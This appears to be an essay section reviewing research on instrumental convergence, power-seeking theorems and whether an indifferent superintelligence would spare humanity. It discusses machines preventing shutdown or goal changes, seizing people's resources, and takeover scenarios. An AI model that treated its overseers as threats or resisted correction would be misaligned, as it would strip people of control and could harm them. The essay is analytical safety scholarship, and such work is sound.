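The first theorem assumes that every feature uses some of the shared budget. If the collectors stand in an unused desert, or high enough for crops to grow underneath, more electricity need not mean less food. The desert helps only until it is full. The theorem also assumes that the score keeps rising. A machine whose goal was 40 square kilometres of collectors and no more would leave 60 for farming, though goals with an upper limit have their own difficulties.

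The lowest possible value may also be tolerable. Suppose 20 square kilometres of the plain are too steep for collectors but can still grow food. The machine stops at 80 square kilometres, and welfare ends at 1,600, well above the 900 it started from. If only 5 are too steep, welfare ends at 475. A superintelligence could presumably level the slopes, and then the minimum would be whatever physics permits, which for farmland is zero.

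Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem accounts for this by guaranteeing a loss only under two conditions. At least one uncounted feature must be able to fall low enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or worse for people. (Formally, for every level of welfare *u*, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) People who are running out of food would not trade their last field for one more collector. If people were always willing to make that trade, the second condition would fail, because their welfare would be the sum of the two areas and would stay at 100 however much farmland disappeared.

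The paper also considers two remedies. The robot could hold constant every feature that its objective leaves out, but somebody would have to tell it what those features are or find a way to limit its overall effect on the world. Alternatively, the person could inspect the results regularly and then change the objective or switch the robot off. For example, a farmer who checked the plain every month could stop the machine at 50 square kilometres.

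Regular inspection works in the model only under certain conditions. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can benefit from it by continually updating its objective to include the features that matter most at that moment, as long as it changes the world slowly enough for them to react and leaves them able to change the objective. A superintelligence might well act too fast, and according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, it would have a reason to stop people from changing its objective.

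### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro and Bostrom gave somewhat different versions of this thesis. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that Omohundro started from microeconomics, the study of how rational agents choose, rather than guesses about machine psychology. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives what appears to be his full list of tendencies: any capable goal-seeking system would protect itself and acquire resources, as his chess robot did, and would also improve itself, keep its goal unchanged and behave like a rational economic agent. Nobody has to program these tendencies into it. For example, a machine that chooses its actions by how many paperclips they produce will normally avoid being wrecked, because a wrecked machine makes no more paperclips.

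In his 2012 version of the argument, Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His list, which overlaps with Omohundro's, consists of survival, an unchanged goal, resources, better thinking and better technology.

These lists suggest that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could hurt people either because it wants their resources or because it regards them as a threat. *Institutional AI* gives the example of a system that only calculates digits of pi, which would still have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. People who can switch the machine off or give it a new goal are an obvious threat. A paperclip maximiser would predict that there would be fewer paperclips if its owners switched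 it to making staples. It would therefore have a reason to prevent the regular revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, even if it had no use for people's resources.

Neither version is precise. A "wide range" of goals could mean nearly all of them or a few thousand unusual ones. And something can be useful for a goal but take more effort or resources to get than it is worth. Several papers have tried to address these problems mathematically.

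### A region the machine does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions, where a machine chooses an action for every region at each step. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The machine's total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. The machine is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region would give it the same score.

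A "cheap lunch" is a plan that may need some resources to start but later returns them and yields more. Building solar panels, for instance, takes energy, but the panels eventually produce more than was used to build them. Suppose the machine is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it score higher elsewhere than it could with no resources from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the region.

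A further theorem covers a machine whose goal gives the region a little weight. Every optimal plan still takes the region's resources if using them elsewhere would add more to the machine's score than the difference between its scores for the region's best and worst states. Suppose a machine can make a million paperclips without touching the plain, or a million and fifty by stripping it. It will strip the plain if an intact plain is worth 40 paperclips to it, but will leave the plain alone if an intact one is worth 60 and these are its only two options.

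They also describe a toy world in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The machine can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s in the regions its goal covers.

Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, and a machine's score depends only on another region, which reads 0000. If the machine leaves the people alone, it can burn two cells in its own region and use the energy to flip the other two, for a score of two. If it burns the people's four cells instead, it can flip all four of its own and score four. The people's reasons for wanting 0110, however good, do not affect the score.

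Giving the people's region some weight in the score would not preserve it either. The machine would turn some of the region's cells into 1s and burn the rest, leaving at most one 0. A machine whose goal gives weight to a region rearranges it to serve that goal, which may be no better for the inhabitants than indifference.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. But the theorems do make clear that an opponent would have to argue that taking people's energy would use up more of the machine's resources than it yielded. Pointing to more energy elsewhere isn't enough, because the machine could take that energy and the people's too. Whether taking people's energy would yield a net gain depends on facts about the Earth, which no theorem can settle.

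The model is also idealised, because the machine knows exactly what its actions will do and exists outside the world it acts on, so damage to the machine needs a special rule. Other powerful agents appear only as predictable parts of the environment.

### Counting goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to specify what the machine cares about, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows if nobody knows. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The machine always chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time.

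In a simplified version of the argument, a machine can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor leading to three rooms, in any of which it can stay for ever. If the machine maximises only its average reward over the long run, its brief time in the corridor makes no difference, and it will choose whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. The four states can be ranked in 24 ways, and shutdown comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, one of the rooms comes first, so the machine avoids shutdown.

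The count doesn't require the machine to fear death or want to live, but it does require the machine to care about more than the next step. A machine that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the corridor, and half the rankings would favour each.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well the machine could do from there, averaged over its possible goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

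*γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how patient the machine is, and *V*\* is the greatest total reward it can get starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the machine is already there. If the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because from there the machine can choose the highest of three rewards.

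The theorem is often summarised as a claim about "most goals". Turner and colleagues take a single set of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way. "Most" means that, whatever rewards they start with, at least as many of these shuffles favour the choice with more options as favour the other choice. They did not survey the goals that engineers give to machines.

A machine that gets a reward of 9 for shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 for the three rooms goes straight to shutdown. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these rewards, 18 move the 9 to one of the rooms, and only the other 6 send the machine to shutdown. Being in this minority does not make the machine hard to build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely in practice than others.

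Their general result guarantees only that at least half of the shuffles make it best to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raises that guaranteed share to three-quarters for the small world used as the running example in the earlier paper. The share can be far higher in larger worlds. In Pac-Man, where one wrong turn ends the game and the other turns keep thousands of end states within reach, the follow-up suggests that perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make it best to die immediately.

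Even a machine that always avoided shutdown need not take anybody's land. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient machines would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering other agents.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for danger depends on three claims that people tend to run together:

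- power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power;
- they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point more formally. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, once each is properly weighted.

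Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for danger depends on agents that would take over the world. He adds that power, in their sense, is not necessarily sinister, since even a machine devoted to saving whales would prefer to be in a better position to save them. This is a fair criticism, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it by calling their claim about resources a conjecture.

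His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and the corridor still leads to three rooms, the best of the ten final states is in Dreamland 70 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most machines would go there.

If that is right, engineers can remove the danger just by telling their machines about Dreamland. But a sensible machine might treat all seven ways of counting sheep as much the same, and then we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer, which is the more convincing one. It also undermines the original result, because the figure of three in four came from describing what the machine does after the corridor as three states and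 shutdown as one.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and adding these options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of his values that would lead him to do something terrible. But it hardly increases the chance that he will, because he did not get his values at random. A machine would get its goals from its design and training, so the objection seems decisive against treating three in four as the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown, though it does not show that the true probability is low.

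Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep its options open need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow therefore thinks nobody can show that machines would seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want.

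Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the original thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He supposes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goal is random, subject to three mild conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no goal is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Given two options, such an agent is almost certain to choose one that widens its range in every direction. If one option only adds some possibilities without removing any, the agent is still more likely to choose it than the other.

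Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

An easily pleased agent might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it chooses the veto. A hard-to-please agent might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it chooses the boost. Someone who does not know the agent's goal cannot predict which option it will prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

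Tarsney's results predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it could already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power, the thesis might predict very little. The argument about indifferent goals assumes a machine able to take what people need, so it concerns the kind of world in which Tarsney's results are most useful.

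Tarsney leaves open whether one agent's power must come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has absolute power over the pizza. But this works only because they all defer to each other, and even agents who defer to each other cannot use the same iron for both a radiator and a plough.

### When the goal is known

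Most of these objections are about predicting what a machine will do when its goal is unknown, but here the goal is specified. We can work out an entropy maximiser's use for sunlight and planets from its goal and some physics, without assuming what goals most machines would have. Similarly, we can predict what termites would do to a wooden house without knowing what most insects eat.

Once the goal is fixed, the machine can rank all its options by how well it expects each to achieve that goal, so Tarsney's choice between a veto and a boost has a definite answer. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to choose Dreamland, because counting sheep makes no paperclips, however many ways there are of doing it. Shuffled versions of the goal are irrelevant. The goal also supplies the substantive assumption about the machine's desires that Gallow asks for.

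People might still be useful to such a machine as company or trading partners, as Gallow's remark about interaction suggests, but an entropy maximiser would value their company only for its effect on entropy.

Thorstad's bank example also changes if the man wants only money, because he would then rob the bank if he could get away with it and the haul was worth the trouble. A maximiser with an indifferent goal likewise has no competing values to stop it short of catastrophe, so Thorstad's third claim is no longer much harder to establish than his second. The haul must still be worth the trouble, which is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition that the region offers a "cheap lunch".

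Working out a machine's needs directly can also show that it needs very little. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the first thousand digits of pi could do so on a laptop.

The objection that agents weigh several goals matters for whether a wholly single-minded machine would ever exist, and it also matters a good deal if a real machine is only *nearly* single-minded. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the machine's concern for people only has to outweigh the extra amount it could get by taking what they need, not its main goal as a whole. The machine in the paperclip example spared the plain when an intact plain was worth 60 paperclips to it, although it could make a million elsewhere. This is less reassuring than it could be, because it is hard to give a machine the right kind of concern. As the world of 0s and 1s showed, a machine that cares about the wrong feature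 of people's surroundings may rebuild those surroundings.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that obsession with a single goal would confine a machine to a very small niche. An astronomical number of intermediate steps might lead to any given goal. In this account, an agent with many values can ignore most of these steps, because its values direct it towards the kinds that have worked in the past. Those values sometimes conflict, so the agent has to compromise, unlike the single-minded optimiser in the usual stories.

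If this is correct, a machine with only one goal would never become a superintelligence. But a machine can follow rules of thumb about which steps tend to work without having those steps as goals in themselves. Traditional chess programs, for example, count a queen as worth about nine pawns, which helps them choose between positions when they cannot calculate to the end of the game. They will still give up the queen to force checkmate.

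## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave humans the little they need?

The Earth is a very small part of the solar system, and people use very little of the sunlight it receives. A machine that could collect the Sun's whole output, and later the matter of other galaxies, would seem to lose almost nothing by leaving us alone. This objection is common among effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, but many other people think of it too.

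### Four and a half parts in ten billion

By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres), it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. The Earth, whose radius *R* is 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres, blocks a disc of area π*R*<sup>2</sup>. The share it catches is therefore

π*R*<sup>2</sup>/(4π*d*<sup>2</sup>) = (*R*/2*d*)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

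or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Human bodies run on much less. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), allows 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. An entropy maximiser would also lose less than the full 4.5 parts by leaving us our daylight, because the Earth already turns most of that light into infrared.

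Yudkowsky still expects the machine to take the Earth's sunlight. He compares asking it to leave a hole in its shell of solar collectors, so that some sunlight reaches the Earth, to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18. That sum is the same share of a $170 billion fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money to a stranger who asks. He could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks such a purchase depends almost entirely on his wanting the biscuit, not on the size of his fortune.

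Yudkowsky doesn't deny that billionaires give money away. His comparison concerns only things that the billionaire has no interest in. Random generosity would not help much either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, which is far fewer than the number of things he might buy.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the similar objection that the machine could leave people alone and mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that it can mine asteroids and also take the resources people use, and a pure maximiser would do both as long as it gained more than it lost by taking those resources.

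Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the size of the solar system is irrelevant to the objection. If the machine cares about people, it could support them on 800 gigawatts in a much smaller system, and if it doesn't, extra space won't save them. But size does matter for a machine that cares very slightly, which might spare people if that took a ten-billionth of the resources it could have, and not if it took a tenth.

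### The cost at the start

Sparing people would require the machine to give up matter and time as well as sunlight, so the share of sunlight alone is a poor measure of what it would lose.

| What people would keep | What the machine would give up |
|---|---|
| Enough energy to run eight billion bodies | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that falls on the Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output |
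| The Earth itself | About half the mass of the four rocky planets |
| One month in which the machine holds back | Up to 1.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of the matter it could ever reach |

A machine that needed rock and metal for its first collectors could hardly ignore half of the nearby supply. Mercury and the asteroids might provide enough for a while, but the machine would start on Earth, where all its factories would be.

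The machine also needs less at that stage, so the Earth's resources are larger relative to its needs. Soares suggests that it might burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight falling there, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years. A rough calculation supports this figure for land. Living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. The Sun emits that much in a twentieth of a millisecond, but the same amount would cover humanity's present energy use for thirty years.

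The resources elsewhere in space would not draw the machine away from the solar system either. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. The essay treats this mass as material for computers, but an entropy maximiser could use it too. If a machine took the Sun apart, there would be no daylight, and people would need another source of power.

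If the machine spared humans, it would probably lose the most through delay. The expansion of the universe carries about one part in five billion of the reachable matter out of reach each year, so delaying the machine's first spacecraft by a month to keep the Earth liveable would lose it about one part in sixty billion. That fraction is tiny, but it amounts to ordinary matter with the mass of nearly fifty billion Suns. By comparison, the daylight on the Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

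In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks rapid industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate well before any shell dimmed the Sun. He guesses that avoiding this would slow the machine by "more like a month than a year", and that sparing people would take between one part in a billion and one in a trillion of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt has a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year.

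Neither of them shows a calculation, but such a figure might come from reasoning like this. Suppose the machine's industry doubles in size every month, and it has to move its factories into space one doubling earlier than it otherwise would to keep the Earth cool. It then loses about a month. If space industry proved hard to start, the machine might have to forgo several doublings, and if industry doubled only every few years, each lost doubling would delay it by years.

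### Trade

A pure entropy maximiser can take into account anything that would help it increase entropy, even indirectly. For example, it would trade with people if doing so led to more entropy.

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks this is because we can't talk to them. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that a colony would work for about $5 a day. It could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, a job for which American cleaners charge about $35 an hour. If ants could understand us, even those without useful skills could agree to leave the kitchen in exchange for honey in the garden, which would save us the effort of killing them.

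A machine could talk to us, so the comparison with ants fails in that respect. Grace concedes that machines will eventually do everything people can do, but she doubts that this will happen as soon as they become powerful. Her doubt seems right, because an early machine might depend on people to run power stations and repair chip factories, and would then have reason to keep them fed. But offering to move out of the machine's way would help people only if they could move somewhere it had no use for.

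The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer more hope, because it implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

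Freedonia gains an hour by trading. But if it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's farmland and letting the Sylvanians starve, it would do better without them. Ricardo's law does not cover this option because it assumes that both countries' workers go on existing. Yudkowsky gives the example of the European settlement of the Americas, where the newcomers often found taking the land more profitable than trading with the people living on it.

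The same goes for wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that no economic law keeps the price of human labour above what people need to live on, and that there are far fewer horses now than before the car. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops store roughly one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so growing that food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Once a machine can get more out of those 10,000 watts than the person contributes, it loses by keeping the person alive. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise argues that it would make more sense to use the inputs that sustain people to produce more AI labour.

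Comparative advantage can help people who already have some protection against theft. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a machine so much more productive than its human trading partner that it would try to seize the human's resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. It would trade if there were firm guarantees against seizure. But we cannot assume such guarantees when a superintelligence can take whatever it wants, so trade probably protects people only while the machine still needs them.

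### War and rivals

Fighting people might also take a lot of resources or be dangerous. Damage to an entropy maximiser's factories would reduce the entropy it could produce, and a weak machine might do better to wait before attacking. Greenblatt adds that the machine might want human allies during a transition, which would be a reason to avoid killing people on a large scale.

The danger can also be a reason to kill. Christiano thinks that mass killing might be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win, or that it might carry out threats to make people back down. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would simply look on while rapid industry killed them, because he thinks they would fight back. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

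Human engineers might still threaten a superintelligence that is too strong for human armies. Soares argues that humans, having just built one superintelligence, could build another, which might be a real competitor. He thinks it would be easier for the first to take people apart than to watch them closely enough, forever, to catch every attempt.

Another commenter on Soares's post replies that assigning several superintelligent police officers to watch every living person would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use. This may well be true, but it only reduces the resources needed to spare people. A wholly indifferent machine would compare the resources needed to provide guards, food and living space permanently with those needed to remove everybody once, and it would need some positive reason to keep people alive.

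Competition between machines could put humans in more danger. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. A lone machine that delays for a month loses only one part in sixty billion of the resources it could eventually use, because no rival takes the rest in the meantime. In a race, the same delay might let a competitor take most of them. Machines that would all agree to spare people if they could might then destroy the Earth's climate, because none of them can risk being the first to slow down.

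### Knowledge and distant buyers

Humans are the only technological civilisation we know of. A machine that expected to meet others might study us to learn how such beings behave, and an entropy maximiser would value this knowledge if it helped to avoid a war or strike a bargain. But it could record a great deal about people, including their genomes and the structure of their brains, and experiment on copies. It would not need eight billion of us in working order. (A machine that wanted knowledge for its own sake would have a different goal.)

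A superintelligence might preserve humans so that it could sell them to aliens who cared about them, if it ever met any. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would store people's brain states for this purpose, but he doubts that people who ask why the AI would kill us are thinking of survival in an alien zoo. A reader of Greenblatt's notes points out that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for our absence.

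A stranger version of the bargain involves simulations. Christiano suggests that civilisations which want to survive could simulate machines that wrongly believe they have already won, then offer them resources if they behave kindly. A machine that could not rule out being inside such a simulation would have to take the offer into account. Let *p* be the chance that it is being tested, *r* the reward for sparing people and *c* the cost of sparing them, with *r* and *c* both measured as shares of everything the machine could hope to get. It does better to spare them if

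*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *c* is one part in sixty billion, the machine sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is being tested, and passing would earn it a thousandth of everything, then the left side is about sixty times the right. Even a faint suspicion of a test could therefore be enough to make the machine spare humans, despite its indifference to them, as long as the simulators can reward it with entropy.

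The machine cannot observe the simulators, so it has to guess what they reward. If it thinks others are just as likely to reward destroying humanity, the two possibilities cancel out. Greenblatt relies partly on a related idea, that agents who can never communicate can still cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. He admits that the machine would have to take at least some of these mechanisms seriously for his argument to work, and that it isn't obvious it would. Soares says that one such proposal has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. These bargains leave premise 4, that the machine has no sufficient reason to spare people, less than certain, but it would be reckless to depend on them.

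### A little concern

An entropy maximiser gives no weight to human welfare. But a real machine might have several aims and give human welfare a very small weight among them. That might be enough for it to spare people, since doing so would use so few of its resources.

Christiano thinks this is the central issue. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and he says most human societies would pay much more than that for purposes such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences of this kind, and knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care about us at all. A machine that valued human survival at one ten-billionth of everything else it could have would accept a delay of up to six months to ensure that humans survived.

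Greenblatt, in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", gives rough numbers for the case where AIs seize power against their developers' intentions. He estimates an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, through either concern or a bargain, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that small motives exist and are enough to keep industry from killing most people.

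A small motive to spare humans might fail because the machines are racing one another, or because they are so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to them. They might also simply never act on it. Human organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take few resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI could care about humans in a way that would not help us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a machine that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or its other preferences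 might lead it to alter us, as conservationists might remove an agonising parasite from a forest they were otherwise trying to preserve.

Christiano and Soares thus disagree more about what a slightly caring machine would do than about the resources needed to spare humanity. Christiano thinks its concern could well resemble the ordinary concern people have for weaker creatures. Soares thinks it fairly likely that a machine would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he wouldn't count being replaced by an improved imitation as survival. Human behaviour supports either view, since we have protected some species and altered or exterminated others. The reader of Greenblatt's notes who raised the difficulty about aliens gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that a machine would have even a small motive to spare us, partly because designers skilled enough to give it the right kind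 of concern would probably have prevented the takeover too.

### Alive but not in control

Survival can mean several things here, some of them grim. Greenblatt notes that a machine only slightly motivated to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running the scans on a computer would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the machine's resources. A commenter on the forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence intent on using still less could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

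Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would carry a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and that, on average, about half of the people then alive would die. These estimates cover AIs with many different goals. If AIs held effectively all the power and had no motive at all to keep people alive, he expects that everyone would die. That expectation applies to a pure entropy maximiser, unless it would gain something by keeping us alive.

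Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that the present course of AI development will probably leave people alive, perhaps comfortably so, but never in control of more than a tiny part of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call confinement to such a "terrarium" a cosmic-scale tragedy, because people could otherwise have spread among the stars.

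A commenter on Soares's post argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter says that anyone who expects humanity to survive without power should therefore not tell the public that everyone will die, just as climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares replies that every plausible future he sees for humanity after an AI takeover involves something he would squarely call death.

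The commenter is right to separate the two outcomes, which are vastly different for people alive today. But a drastic and permanent loss of control can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* points out that a takeover need not be a loss, since it could in theory increase what humanity can achieve. A machine that cared about people might bring that about, but an indifferent one would have no reason to. People who survived because it hoped to sell them would be safe only while it expected the price to cover the cost of keeping them.

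## Are some indifferent goals safer than others?

A machine that wants one proof of a theorem can stop once it has the proof, but a paperclip maximiser can always use more steel. Indifferent goals therefore differ in how much of the world they give a machine reason to take. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

- Would more energy and matter always let the machine achieve more?
- Do results count wherever they occur, or only in one place?
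- Do results count for ever, or only until some date?
- Would living people happen to help?

| Goal | Always gains from more resources? | Counts everywhere? | Counts for ever? | Would people help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | As early labour |
| Digits of pi | Yes | Yes | Yes | As early labour |
| One finished proof | Until the proof exists | No, one copy is enough | No | Perhaps as checkers |
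| Open futures | Usually | As far as the machine can reach in time | Up to a chosen horizon | Only if their futures count |
| Knowledge | While anything is unknown | Yes | Yes | As specimens, for a time |
| Doing nothing | No | No | Yes, but idleness uses nothing | Not needed |

The question about resources matters most, because a goal that concerns only a small place can still require vast resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make a thimble of metal in one laboratory as cold as possible, and nothing outside the thimble affects its score. Heat always leaks in, and pumping it out takes more work the colder the metal gets. If a millionth of a watt leaks in and the room is at 300 K, a perfect refrigerator needs 0.0003 watts to hold the thimble at 1 K and 300 watts to hold it at a millionth of a kelvin. Each further tenfold drop in temperature takes ten times the power. The machine could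 therefore find a use for a power station, and eventually for a star. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems also imply that a machine indifferent to a region may still take the region's resources.

For nearly every goal in the table, the answer to the last question is bad for people. Open futures and knowledge look like the safest goals, because people are unpredictable and worth studying.

### Causal path entropy

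*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed the "causal entropy" on Tegmark's list. This causal path entropy depends on how many different paths a system might follow from its present state over a period *τ*, whereas ordinary entropy describes the present state itself.

A marble in a corridor of five squares rolls at random to a neighbouring square every second. If it starts in the middle, it can take four equally likely paths in two seconds, which gives a path entropy of 2 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) If it starts one square from an end, its path entropy is 1.5 bits. If it starts at an end, its path entropy is only 1 bit, because the wall leaves only one possible first move. A force that pushed the marble towards higher path entropy would push it to the middle.

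The general definition is

*S*<sub>c</sub>(*X*, *τ*) = −*k* ∫ Pr(*x*(*t*) | *x*(0)) ln Pr(*x*(*t*) | *x*(0)) *Dx*(*t*).

Pr(*x*(*t*) | *x*(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path *x*(*t*) if it starts in its present state *x*(0). The integral runs over all paths of duration *τ*, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Wissner-Gross and Freer then define a force,

*F* = *T*<sub>c</sub>∇*S*<sub>c</sub>,

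where ∇*S*<sub>c</sub> points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and *T*<sub>c</sub> sets the strength of the push. No such force acts on real marbles. They added it to simulated objects to see what would happen.

In the first simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre, like the marble. In the second, a pole hung from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and balanced it, apparently because a balanced pole can easily move to any other angle.

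The other two simulations imitated tests that psychologists give to animals. In one, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a third disc into the tube, which freed the small one. In the other, two discs in separate compartments had to pull both ends of a string at about the same time to bring an object within reach. The force acted on each disc independently, but they lined up and pulled together. In all four simulations, these behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and *τ* was long enough. For the cart, *τ* had to exceed the time the pole needs to swing through half a circle.

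These are striking results for one equation. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross said that he and his colleagues regarded the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He also said that Entropica, the software that ran the tests, needs no explicit goal, but maximising *S*<sub>c</sub> is itself a very demanding goal.

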